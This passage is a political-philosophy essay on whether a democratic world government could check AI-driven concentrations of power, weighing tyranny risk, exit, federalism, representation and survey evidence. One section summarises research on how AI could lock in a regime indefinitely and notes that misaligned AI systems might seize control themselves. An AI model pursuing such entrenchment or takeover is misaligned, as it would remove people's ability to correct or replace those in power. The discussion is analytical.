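The traditional way to stop anyone from taking over a world force is to build it from national contingents that their governments can recall. But the power to recall troops also lets governments abandon a justified mission. During the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, Belgium withdrew its peacekeepers after ten of them were murdered, and the Security Council then cut the mission from about 2,500 people to 270. A contingent from the country the force was supposed to restrain would be even less dependable.

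Several countries could instead hold keys to the force's weapons, with a minimum number of keys needed to use them. Suppose there are nine keys, and plotters have a one-in-five chance of buying any particular holder. Each holder also has a one-in-five chance of refusing to support a justified action. If the holders act independently, the number of keys required makes a large difference:

| Keys required | Chance that plotters get enough | Chance that refusals block a justified action |
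|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |

Allies would tend to act together, which would make both failures more likely. Keys also offer limited protection against someone who has the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. Moscow had the launch codes, but experts disagreed about how long Ukraine would need to get around them.

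Keys could be more useful for AI chips. A manufacturer could design chips to stop working unless several countries renewed the chips' licence every 30 days. A government that seized a data centre would then have at most a month to use it, which would restore some of the warning time that Baruch counted on. But the lock would have to withstand a government that could take the chips apart, and the countries holding the keys could threaten to shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips.

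Another safeguard would be to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) advocate in *Law-Following AI*. This would settle in advance what Forethought's robot soldiers should do when a president breaks the law. It would not help if a captured parliament had changed the law, as Hungary's did by legal means. A world force would also need a rule for which law to follow when a national court and a world court disagreed. The right to change the force's software would give as much power as commanding it, so several countries would have to approve each update, which would delay urgent repairs.

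With these arrangements, a world democracy could probably stop the company in the earlier test case. Inspectors would notice the robot factories, the chip licences would expire, and the company's home government would face a force larger than its own. But if the company was already years ahead when the inspectors arrived, its government could refuse them entry, and nobody could safely force it to let them in. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when other countries could only ask it to share control.

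## Whether a democratic world state would turn into a tyranny

An authority that could close any data centre and defeat any national army would be more powerful than any government in history. Anyone who took control of it would have that power, and no outside country could resist them. Premise 4 is that a world democracy would not turn into a tyranny. Many political philosophers doubt this, including some who otherwise sympathise with proposals for a world state.

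### The objection since Kant

Kant feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. The French writer Pierre Dubois had made a similar argument in about 1306. He expected endless rebellions against a single world ruler, because there would be too many people, spread over too great an area, for anyone to restore order.

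Distance matters less now. India has more people than the whole world had when Kant was writing, and it has been a democracy for nearly all of its independent history. But later writers feared tyranny for reasons that don't depend on distance.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that a central authority must be strong enough to protect its members from each other. But the stronger it is, the more each member has to fear from a rival who controls it, and the harder each will fight to control it first. Waltz therefore called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Hannah Arendt thought that a single power holding all the means of violence would be a "forbidding nightmare of tyranny" whatever form it took, because no other sovereign power could limit it. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr worried that people with too little in common would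 not obey a world government willingly, so it would have to rule by authoritarian methods.

More recent critics focus on what would happen after a world state became a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, have ended partly because freer countries existed alongside them. The law professor Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, adds that the victims of a world tyranny would have no other country to escape to.

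These writers make three independent claims. They argue that a world state would be more likely than an ordinary country to fall to tyrants, that its fall would do more harm, and, most seriously, that nobody could ever undo it.

### Would a world democracy be unusually fragile?

Sceptics say that a world democracy would be unlikely to stay democratic because the world is too diverse, poor and unequal. Countries also differ in these ways, and some of their democracies have lasted much longer than others. Koenig-Archibugi therefore tested the claim with data on most countries over 120 years, looking for the features that predict how long a democracy survives.

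There are fewer than 200 countries and a great many features that might matter, including income, religion, language and geography. A model that used them all would partly be fitting accidents of history. Koenig-Archibugi therefore used *lasso*, a statistical method that selects the most useful predictors. It gives each predictor a weight, b, and chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

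The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. When the predictors are unrelated to each other, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.3, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 becomes zero and its predictor drops out of the model.

He then imagined a democratic state with the whole world's population, and used the models to estimate how long it would stay democratic given its diversity, income, inequality and other features. Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, his own summary, describes the state's chance of staying democratic in the long run as "rather high". That chance was similar to the average for countries that have been democratic at some point since 1900.

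This is good evidence against the view that diversity or inequality would doom a world democracy. A common measure of diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, can't exceed 100%, and some countries are already near that limit. Papua New Guinea, for example, has over 800 languages and has held competitive elections since independence in 1975. An earlier article, *Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011), examined supposed "necessary conditions" for democracy and found that they did not rule out a global one.

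If a democratic world state could not recover from a collapse, it would need to be much safer than the average democracy. Germany's first democracy lasted 14 years, and the army took over Chile in 1973, but both countries later became democratic again. Democracies are also least likely to fail when they are rich and have been democratic for decades, which a new world state would not have been.

The world also has features that no country in the data had. It has more than five times as many people as India, the largest country. Some countries have nuclear weapons, and one has most of the world's AI computing power. Few national democracies have contained a province that could fight all the others. When the American South went to war with the rest of the United States in 1861, more than 600,000 people died.

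A more basic difficulty is that every democracy in Koenig-Archibugi's data needed its citizens to work, so no statistical method can use that data to measure how this need affected stability. If the need helped to keep rulers honest, as premise 1 suggests, then some of the stability his models attribute to income or geography came from workers' bargaining power. An automated world state could have the same income but be much less stable. His result is therefore more useful for a world state founded soon than for one founded after machines have taken over most work.

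Every country in the data also had neighbours, but the direction of this bias is less clear. Neighbours can help a democracy survive, as the EU tried to do by withholding money from Hungary. They can also destroy one, as Nazi Germany did when it conquered several democracies and the United States did when it helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. A world state would have neither foreign protectors nor foreign enemies, and its leaders could not use the threat of invasion as an excuse for emergency powers.

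Nobody has shown that a world democracy would be more fragile than a national one. But the evidence that it would be equally durable depends on conditions that advanced AI may remove.

### One state or many

Even if a world democracy were as durable as any other democracy, there would be only one. If a democracy has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The Cato Institute uses the same example but mistakenly gives 37%, rather than 63%, as the chance that the democracy breaks down.

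If the world instead had ten democracies with the same yearly risk, and those risks were independent, the chance that all ten would fall at some point in the century would be 0.63^10, or about 1%. A world state would be no more likely to fall than any one of the ten, but if it did, everyone would lose their freedom at once.

Dividing the world into ten states of equal size does not reduce the average number of people who suffer, because the average person still has a 63% chance of living in a country that loses its democracy. With ten states, at least one will almost certainly lose its democracy. The advantage of having ten is that at least one will probably stay free, and it can take in refugees and help the others. Allied armies overthrew the Nazis, and the example of Western Europe encouraged people in the Soviet bloc to demand change.

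The 1% figure depends heavily on the states failing independently of one another. Democracies have often failed in waves, as in Europe between the world wars. An economic depression, a popular ideology or a new weapon can endanger many of them at once. The table divides each state's 1% yearly risk into the risk from that state's own problems and the risk from shocks that bring down all ten together.

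| Share of the risk that comes from common shocks | Chance that all ten fall within a century |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One-tenth | 10% |
| Half | 39% |
| All | 63% |

Even a small shared risk removes much of the protection. If ten countries bought robot soldiers that ran the same software, one hidden flaw could compromise all ten.

A dictator who took over one state might also conquer the others. Dictators have taken over many democracies, and none has gone on to rule the world, but one with a decisive strategic advantage might. If the ruler of each fallen state had a 5% chance of conquering the rest, there would be a 28% chance that one ruler would conquer all ten states within the century. At 15%, the chance would be about 63%, the same as for one world state, and above that ten separate states would be more dangerous.

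The calculation assumes that a world state and a national democracy face the same yearly risk, but nobody knows whether they do. It also treats the ten states as equals, whereas today a ruler of the United States would have a far better chance of dominating other countries than a ruler of Belgium. Still, it shows that the more likely AI is to let one country dominate the others, the weaker the case for relying on many separate states.

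Recovery matters as much as survival. *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* used records of political regimes between 1800 and 2018 to estimate how often countries move between democracy and autocracy. It puts the characteristic lifetime of a democracy at 244 years and that of an autocracy at 69. For a state that simply alternates between the two, the long-run share of time under autocracy is

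length of autocracy / (length of democracy + length of autocracy) = 69 / (244 + 69) ≈ 22%

This simple version is too optimistic, because many countries are neither full democracies nor full autocracies, and by the study's estimate, only about 46% will be full democracies in the long run. But it is good enough to compare many states with one. The chance that ten independent states would all be autocracies at the same time is about one in four million, while the chance that a single world state would be an autocracy is 22%.

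Those recoveries happened in a world with many countries, where outsiders sometimes helped by invading, withholding money or sheltering exiles. A world autocracy would face no outside pressure, so it might last longer. If it lasted ten times as long (690 years), the world would spend 74% of its time under autocracy, even if democracy lasted as long as before.

The claim that a world state's fall would do more harm is therefore persuasive, unless one country could conquer the others anyway.

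### The loss of exit

People who cannot vote out a bad government can sometimes leave it. Somin calls this "foot voting" and considers it better in some ways than voting in elections. One vote almost never changes an election result, so most voters have little reason to study politics. Someone choosing a country to live in will get the government they choose, so they have a good reason to learn about it first.

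People's ability to leave can also restrain governments that want them to stay. East Germany built a wall because it was losing so many workers. A government that didn't need workers would not have to build one, and might be glad to see its critics go. Automation would therefore weaken exit as a check on rulers, though it would still be valuable as a way to escape them.

Few people can use that refuge, however. The UN counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, less than 4% of the world's population. Many others would like to move, but no country will let them in. Somin admits that a world government could help by opening the borders between its members. A Zimbabwean who disliked the government in Harare could then move to Canada without a visa. That would make it easier to escape a bad national government, but nobody could escape a bad world government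 by moving.

This would be a good exchange if the world government handled only a few matters, such as weapons, the largest AI systems and the taxation of great fortunes, because the policies that affect people's daily lives would still differ between countries, and people could choose among them. The exchange would be terrible if a tyrant controlled the world government and could send police anywhere.

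Exit is also most useful to the people whom a world democracy is supposed to restrain. Somin opposes the 15% minimum tax on multinational companies because he wants governments to compete for investment. When California proposed a tax on billionaires, some left before the vote. A founder who moves to avoid a tax gives a few people more power over everyone else, while a person who flees the secret police does not. A world authority could tax fortunes wherever their owners live and still guarantee everyone the right to move between countries.

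Member countries could also have a right to leave. Britain left the EU peacefully in 2020, which would have been much harder if the EU had controlled Britain's army. But if any country could leave a world state, the country with the most advanced AI might leave first. A compromise would let members take back control of everything except dangerous weapons and very large data centres, which inspectors would continue to visit. A world tyrant would probably ignore this rule, so it would help only if members could still defend themselves to some extent.

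### Whether a tyranny could become permanent

Every tyranny so far has either ended or is still fairly young. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) attributes this to what he calls the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last, so it has to shield future leaders from outside ideas. But a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals, and one that stays open risks producing a reformer. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began opening China's economy two years after Mao's.

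Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger because a world regime, having no rivals, could isolate itself without falling behind anyone. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate, which he admits involves guesswork, of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In the same work he raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. Such figures can't be derived from data, but the gap between them shows how much his argument relies on rival states.

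North Korea is a partial counterexample. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. Kim Jong Un kept the system even though he went to school in Switzerland. But North Korea has fallen very far behind South Korea, as Caplan would expect, and has survived partly because China protects it. This history suggests that a regime can solve the problem of succession without new technology. A world regime would not face North Korea's disadvantages, because there would be no rival states for it to fall behind or need protection from.

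Advanced AI might remove the need for successors. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

They first argue that an AI system that had learned a ruler's wishes in detail could answer new questions about them long after the ruler's death. Without such a system, followers disagree about what a dead ruler wanted, and written instructions never cover every case. Exact copies in many places, with the error correction that computers already use, would protect the system from gradual corruption and local accidents.

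The institution would then need workers who follow those wishes. Human officials also want other things, such as safety and status, and each generation has its own opinions. AI systems could do all the work instead. If some of them changed their goals as they learned, the institution could restart them from an old copy, or ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of a majority going wrong would be about 0.03%. Voting would not help if all the copies made the same mistake, so the institution could also test them in simulations and avoid situations that confused them.

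Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies and natural disasters. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, its loyal AI systems could far outnumber everyone else. It could watch people closely enough to stop them from building a rival power or dangerous weapons, and it could prevent anyone from leaving for space. Few natural disasters could destroy AI systems with copies all over the planet.

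Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be feasible and don't estimate how likely it is. Much depends on whether developers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, a problem nobody has yet solved. If developers don't, a tyrant could not trust an automated government to stay loyal. But the researchers think the AI systems might then take control themselves.

A tyranny that lasted two centuries would outlast everyone alive when it began, so the danger doesn't depend on claims about millions of years, which are impossible to test. Foreign intervention, the deaths of rulers and social change have all helped to end past regimes. A world state would rule out foreign intervention, and AI could make the deaths of rulers and social change less of a threat to the regime.

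If a world democracy could not recover from collapse, even a low, constant risk would eventually end it permanently. With a 0.1% risk each year, it would last a thousand years on average before falling. To avoid an eventual fall, the risk would have to keep shrinking.

Forethought lists ensuring that people make future decisions democratically as one suitable goal for a lasting institution. AI systems might help achieve this by refusing to serve any official who cancelled an election or stayed on after losing one. This would make a rule permanent, but not a ruler, so it would not be entrenchment in the sense used here. But someone would have to define a fair election, and a mistake or deliberate loophole in the definition could last as long as the system did. Letting large majorities in many countries revise the rule would be safer, though a tyrant who had captured those majorities could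 then revise it too.

Even without a tyrant, a world of separate, free countries could permanently lose control of its future. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture, for example, spread because groups that farmed had an advantage over groups that didn't, not because people decided together to adopt it. Similarly, countries might hand one decision after another to AI because any that refused would fall behind. Assadi thinks a world government could prevent this, as could strong cooperation between countries or weapons that favoured defence over attack.

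The risk of a permanent tyranny depends greatly on when the world state is founded. If it were founded while its officials and soldiers were still human, people could more easily overthrow it if it went wrong. After full automation, a tyrant could take over a state that already had everything it needed to last indefinitely.

### Limiting a world state's power

Almost every modern proposal for a world state, including the universal republic, is federal, so a tyrant who captured the central government would control only part of what governments do.

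Somin replies that central governments tend to grow anyway, especially in a crisis, and cites the United States, Canada and Australia. American federal spending rose from about 2% of national output in 1913 to about 23% in 2024. This is a fair reason to doubt that constitutional limits would hold. But the United States also became more democratic in that time, partly because the central government grew stronger. Strict limits on central power can protect local tyrants. Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting for generations, until the federal government used its power to end this in the 1960s.

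Not all federal systems centralise so much. After seventy years, the EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' output. Its members kept their own taxes and armies and can refuse to give it more, which probably protects them better than any treaty clause.

Control of armed force is therefore the most important power to divide. Keeping the world force weaker than all national armies combined would address Arendt's concern, because other powers could limit the centre, but it would bring back the risk of civil war that Waltz feared. Taking away national armies would make war less likely but a tyranny harder to overthrow. A constitution can therefore reduce one of the two dangers Kant feared only by accepting more of the other.

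Some risk of civil war seems better than a risk of tyranny, because a tyranny with automated police might never end, as wars do. This holds only if neither side would use nuclear weapons, so the world authority would have to control those before anything else. Members would also have to unite against a tyrant in time, but a clever one would start by oppressing a few unpopular countries and rewarding the rest.

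Other writers want to avoid a single supreme authority. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would divide the final say between levels of government, so that a world body could enforce its decisions on some matters and states could decide others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks a hierarchical world state is impractical and prefers a system in which countries restrain each other through binding mutual obligations. Both plans would make it harder to seize all power at once. Deudney's would protect better against tyranny, but it would struggle to restrain the robot-building company whose own government protects it, because that would again depend on other countries' willingness to act.

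In Pogge's version, much would depend on how powers were divided between the world body and national governments. A world body with final authority over weapons and advanced AI might use them to take over schools, courts and newspapers. National governments would therefore need to share control of the weapons and AI chips. The world body should have no role in running national elections or licensing the press, even when it has good reasons to want one.

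These designs can be compared by how well they meet three aims for institutions described by the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni. She belongs to the republican school, which defines freedom as security from other people's arbitrary power. According to Koenig-Archibugi, she thinks republicans disagree about world government because each emphasises only one or two of the three aims: bringing informal power under rules, avoiding too much concentration of power, and encouraging citizens to be active and watchful.

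Today's system of separate states does badly on the first aim, limiting informal power, because a rich company or a powerful country can impose its will on foreigners without answering to them. It does better on the second, avoiding concentrated power, because nobody controls everything. A world state would do better on the first and worse on the second, since it could bring trillionaires and great powers under common rules only by creating an authority strong enough to do so. Republicans who care only about informal power will tend to favour a world state, and those who care only about concentration will oppose it. Ronzoni advises balancing all three aims, which favours a world authority with a few strong powers over one that governs everything.

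Defenders of world democracy also argue that the tyranny objection often compares a corrupted world state with an idealised world of free countries. Most people already live under governments they cannot vote out. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit rejects a world state as infeasible, but he lists other states, corporations and powerful individuals among those who can dominate a people from outside. James Bohman, also a republican, argues that democracies themselves dominate the outsiders who must live with their decisions, and compares them to gated communities.

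This reply has some force even if a world democracy is fragile. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year and could never recover, someone born at its founding could expect about 63 of the next 100 years to be democratic. Only about one person in four lives in an electoral democracy today, so even a rather unreliable world democracy could be an improvement for most people.

People who already live in stable democracies would be taking a larger risk for a smaller gain. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations will care more about what happens after the first century than during it, because a permanent tyranny could affect far more people than are alive now. Somin thinks the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50%, but he considers the outcome so terrible that even a small chance should count heavily. Leaving countries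 separate calls for the same caution if one of them might use AI to conquer the rest.

These safeguards could make a world democracy reasonably safe if people established it before full automation, limited its powers and left its members able to resist it together, but the risk of permanent tyranny would still be too great to ignore. The safeguards also depend on Ronzoni's third aim. Voters in Brazil or Japan would have to recognise an abuse of power in Nigeria as a threat to themselves, and be willing to vote against leaders who were treating Brazil and Japan well.

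## Whether the world's people could govern as one electorate

No constitution could protect a world democracy if its voters didn't care about abuses of power in other countries. Many critics doubt that they would. Their slogan is "no global demos, no global democracy", a *demos* being the group of people entitled to govern together in a democracy. Their argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

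- People can govern themselves democratically only if they already share a language, trust each other or feel that they have a common fate.
- The world's people don't have these things in common.
- They can't acquire them, or only at a terrible cost.
- A world democracy is therefore not worth pursuing.

### Whether a people has to come first

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that free institutions were next to impossible in a country whose peoples spoke different languages. The political theorist Laura Valentini argues in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* that citizens need some trust in each other and some agreement on basic principles, such as individual rights, but not much solidarity. Most democracies are too large for their citizens to feel much solidarity anyway, and a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a Spanish banker.

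On language, the historical evidence mostly supports her. Fewer than half of Indians speak Hindi as their mother tongue, and India has held national elections since 1951. All French men got the vote in 1848, although an official survey 15 years later found that about a quarter of the population spoke no French. Schools and military service then spread French, so institutions created the common language that Mill thought had to come first. But the schools punished children for speaking Breton, and the voters of 1848 elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte president, who overthrew the republic three years later.

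Democracy doesn't seem to need much general trust. Fewer than one in ten Brazilians tell pollsters that most people can be trusted, yet Brazil has had competitive elections since the 1980s.

Valentini accepts that the world's people couldn't govern together now. She imagines a democratic world climate body ordering the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, and she expects the country would refuse. An order to break up America's leading AI company would be a similar test, because outvoted Americans would have to believe that the majority had a right to decide.

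But she denies that this makes the goal worthless. When slavery was widespread, nobody could have shown exactly how to abolish it, but giving up for that reason would have been a mistake. She also considers the argument, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that peoples form by resisting a common oppressor, so a world people would need a world despot first. She replies that communities have also united against shared dangers, such as war. This is less reassuring when the danger is concentrated power, because people might unite against it only after someone had become too powerful to remove.

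Her defence works for a distant ideal, which is all she claims. But Premise 5 has a deadline, and the French took generations to acquire a common language. A world democracy founded in the next decade or two would have to rely on roughly the trust that exists today, which is a good reason to give it only a few powers.

### Who belongs to the people

People can't decide by voting who should be allowed to vote, because they would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. In 1918, whether the majority supported Irish independence depended on which electorate was counted. Most Irish constituencies elected candidates who wanted independence, but most of those in the north-east of Ireland didn't, and the United Kingdom as a whole elected a government that opposed it.

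Two common answers to this puzzle are to give a say to everyone subject to a rule, or to everyone whom a decision significantly affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the World Trade Organization, whose rules don't bind countries outside it but do affect their trade. Similarly, a nuclear power station near a border endangers neighbours who don't have to obey the laws of the country that built it.

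The second answer covers too much if taken literally. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice of husband may greatly affect the men she rejects, but they don't deserve a vote on it. Valentini therefore limits the answer to important interests and to decisions suitable for a public vote.

She argues that a world people exists under either answer, at least for some matters. Every country's border guards restrict where everyone else can go, and international property rules bind nearly everyone. Climate change affects everyone, as would an AI system that let its owner dominate the world.

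The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes, and a climate treaty matters more in the Maldives than in Britain. Valentini replies that people could have a say in proportion to their stakes. That rule would be dangerous in a body meant to restrain the powerful, because a founder with $500 billion in shares has an enormous stake in a vote on breaking up the company and could hire lawyers to argue for a larger say. Equal votes are much safer, although they ignore differences in stakes.

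### How size weakens each citizen

Robert Dahl argued that as a democracy grows, each citizen has less influence and must delegate more to representatives. A member of parliament who listened to constituents for eight hours every day of the year, giving each of them ten minutes, would hear about 17,500 people.

| Assembly | People per member | Time to hear them all |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland's parliament | 6,300 | 4 months |
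| European Parliament | 625,000 | 36 years |
| Lower house of India's parliament | 2.7 million | 153 years |
| World assembly of 800 | 10 million | 585 years |

An individual vote would also count for less. By Penrose's formula, an Indian's chance of casting the deciding vote would fall from one in 48,000 in a national ballot to about one in 113,000 in a world ballot. But Indians now have no vote on how the United States regulates its AI companies. Dahl recognised that a small democracy gives its citizens more influence over a government that can do less. Iceland, for example, could not restrain a large AI company however well its people governed themselves.

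Dahl also worried that voters already struggle to follow national politics and would have even less reason to study world politics. Turnout in European Parliament elections seems to support him. It fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, even as the Parliament gained power, and recovered only to 51% in 2024. In India, though, turnout rose from about 45% in the first national election to 66% in 2024, when more than 640 million people voted. Size alone therefore doesn't cause low turnout. A likely explanation is that Indians are choosing their government, while a European election only indirectly affects who runs the EU.

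India also has about three million elected local councillors. People can take part in local decisions and delegate more distant ones, so a world democracy that handled only a few matters would leave them most of the influence they have now.

### How parties come to be run by a few

Parties are the usual way to make politics manageable for voters. Instead of studying every law, a voter can choose a party whose general aims seem right. Valentini thinks world parties could do the same, and notes that members of the European Parliament tend to vote with their party rather than their country.

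But in 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels claimed that every large organisation, parties included, comes to be run by a few people. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. He had studied Germany's Social Democrats, who believed in equality more than almost any other party. He argued that a mass party needs full-time officials, who soon know more than the members and control the party's newspaper and money. Most members are too busy to challenge them, and the officials come to care more about keeping their positions than about the party's original aims.

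India offers a good deal of support for Michels. Jawaharlal Nehru, his daughter and his grandson, all of the Congress party, led the country for about 37 of its first 42 years. Since 1985, legislators have risked losing their seats if they defy their party's instructions. In the EU, the main parties named candidates for president of the European Commission in 2019, but the national governments chose Ursula von der Leyen, who was not one of those candidates.

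Yet the few who run a party can still lose power to another party. Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and postponed elections in the 1970s, but voters voted her out in 1977. In 1999 the whole European Commission resigned over mismanagement when it faced dismissal by the Parliament. Even Michels's claim about what happens inside organisations has exceptions. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union where two rival parties had regularly alternated in office for decades.

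Bribery makes Michels's law a more serious problem for a world democracy. India passed its 1985 rule to stop legislators from changing parties for money, as Montesinos later paid Peruvian congressmen to do. The rule gives a briber less reason to target ordinary members and much more reason to target party leaders. If three disciplined parties held a majority of an 800-member world assembly, a company might need to bribe only their three leaders. It would be safer to let members vote against their leaders and to elect those leaders by secret ballot, though this would make majorities less reliable.

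### Seats for people who have no free vote

Most people today could not choose their representatives freely. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates governments using the judgments of thousands of experts, found that 74% of the world's population lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides countries into four types. The table shows how many seats each type would get in a 600-member assembly with seats allocated by population.

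| Type of government | Share of people | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy (fair elections and strong checks) | 7% | 42 |
| Electoral democracy (fair elections, weaker checks) | 19% | 114 |
| Electoral autocracy (elections that are not free and fair) | 46% | 276 |
| Closed autocracy (no real electoral competition) | 28% | 168 |

If autocratic governments could choose their countries' delegates, they would control 444 seats, enough for a two-thirds majority. If those seats stayed empty instead, delegates representing a quarter of humanity would make laws for everyone.

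The total depends heavily on India, which Nord and colleagues count as an electoral autocracy. Without it, the share of people in autocracies would be about 56%. India's ruling party lost its majority in 2024 and had to rely on allies, so the country's elections still matter. Another 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that experts could reasonably put them on either side. Nobody should lose a seat because of such a judgment, and members allowed to make it could abuse that power to exclude their rivals.

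A better rule would be to judge each country's election of delegates rather than its whole political system. Independent observers could certify that vote even where national politics was unfair. Hungary was also an electoral autocracy in the 2025 ratings, and four months later its voters replaced their government. In countries like that, well-monitored elections could fill many of the 276 seats with real representatives.

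Closed autocracies would be harder to include. The United Nations ran an election in Cambodia in 1993, and about 90% of registered voters took part. The ruling party came second but refused to give up power, and its leader, Hun Sen, removed the winner by force four years later. Delegates to a world assembly would be harder to remove because they would work abroad, but their government could still threaten their families at home. Exiles could elect delegates more safely, as exiled Tibetans do for their own parliament, but they may want different things from the people who stayed.

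The least bad arrangement might be to let delegates from closed autocracies speak and ask questions but not vote until monitors certified that their country had held a free election. The European Parliament did something similar when it admitted observers from ten countries for a year before those countries joined the EU in 2004. But those observers knew when they would get their votes, whereas Chinese delegates might wait for decades while the assembly made rules for China's AI companies. Letting the Chinese government appoint voting delegates would be worse, because that government would gain power in the name of people who had never chosen it.

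### Voters who favour strong leaders

Voters might freely elect an autocrat. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought a strong leader or the army could govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join a democratic AI project, such as the United States, Japan and Germany, the figure was 31%. Forethought takes this as one reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy.

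Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% for all 24 countries in the 2023 survey, well below 64%. The results range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought probably reached 64% by weighting each country by its population, since India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries. That would be reasonable for a world electorate in which every person has one vote, but it would mean that the weighted average for the other 23 countries was just under half.

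The results also depend on the wording. Pew asked separately about a leader who can act "without interference from parliament or the courts" and about military rule, then counted anyone who approved of either. Median approval was only 26% for such a leader and 15% for military rule, according to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*. A majority in every country also approved of representative democracy. In India, at least a third of people must therefore have approved both of representative democracy and of a system that would end or severely weaken it.

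Many of these people don't seem to be rejecting democracy. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2023 Global Attitudes Survey* (2024), 72% of Indians were satisfied with how their democracy was working, compared with 33% of Americans. When Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, no more than about 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. Poorer people were often more open to authoritarian rule. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of at least one of the two systems, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes. A more equal world might have fewer voters who are open to authoritarian rule, though the survey can't show that poverty causes these views.

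A defender of world democracy can also reply that people who have been denied a vote may value one more. The survey can't test this, because it didn't include China, Russia or any other country without at least some elements of representative democracy. It also asked people about governing their own countries, and someone who would trust a strong Indian leader might not want a strong American or Chinese one to rule India. Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* offers a little indirect evidence for the reply, because its survey found more support for world government when populous countries counted for more.

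People who like democracy may still vote for a leader who promises to ignore the courts. The French voters who elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte president in 1848 did not intend to end their republic, but he overthrew it three years later. A world democracy should therefore have no elected president. Switzerland divides executive power among seven people from several parties, and a similar council would leave a popular strongman much less power to win.

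### What AI translation and deliberation tools could change

The European Parliament works in 24 languages, which makes 552 possible directions of translation. An assembly with 100 languages would have 9,900. Machine translation could make translating on that scale affordable and let voters follow debates in their own language.

AI could also ease the problem Dahl raised about representatives listening to their constituents. If 10 million constituents each wrote a letter of 1,000 tokens, reading them all would cost $1,000 with a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens, or $30,000 with one priced at $3. But the representative would still see only a summary, and a company could use AI to send a million letters from made-up people.

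Recent trials suggest that AI can help people find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that turned the opinions of each small British group into a shared statement, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That year Taiwan's government used AI to help about 450 randomly chosen citizens discuss online scams, and new laws followed within months. In 2025 AI sorted ideas from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, for their city into themes, after nearly 8,000 of them had cast more than a million votes on each other's ideas.

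Each of these trials took place within one country, among people who already shared a government, and no powerful group was asked to give anything up. They show that AI can help an existing political community deliberate, but not that it can create such a community.

In a 2026 handbook reviewed in Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues' *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Serge Sharoff proposes using AI to help people turn everyday experiences into clear political arguments, but warns that the AI could introduce bias or false information. This would be a particular problem for a world assembly, because models already tend to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. A Uyghur speaker who relied on AI to explain a debate might get an account influenced by Chinese state media.

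The people who ran these tools could also become the kind of small ruling group that Michels described, since they could alter what every representative heard by making a few changes to a model's instructions. The assembly should use several independent systems and let anyone compare their summaries with the original letters. But a government that forbids free elections can also block these systems or punish people for using them, so China's 1.4 billion people, the largest group without a vote, could take part freely only if their government allowed it.

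## Whether governments would agree, and how long it would take

If the Chinese government refused to let its people vote for a world assembly, no other government could safely force it to. The same is true of any government with a large army, so a world democracy needs the agreement of the people who hold power now. Premise 5 is that people can build a world democracy before power becomes too concentrated. Public opinion matters mainly in the democracies, where voters could press a reluctant government to agree or vote out a government that was willing to.

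### What people tell pollsters

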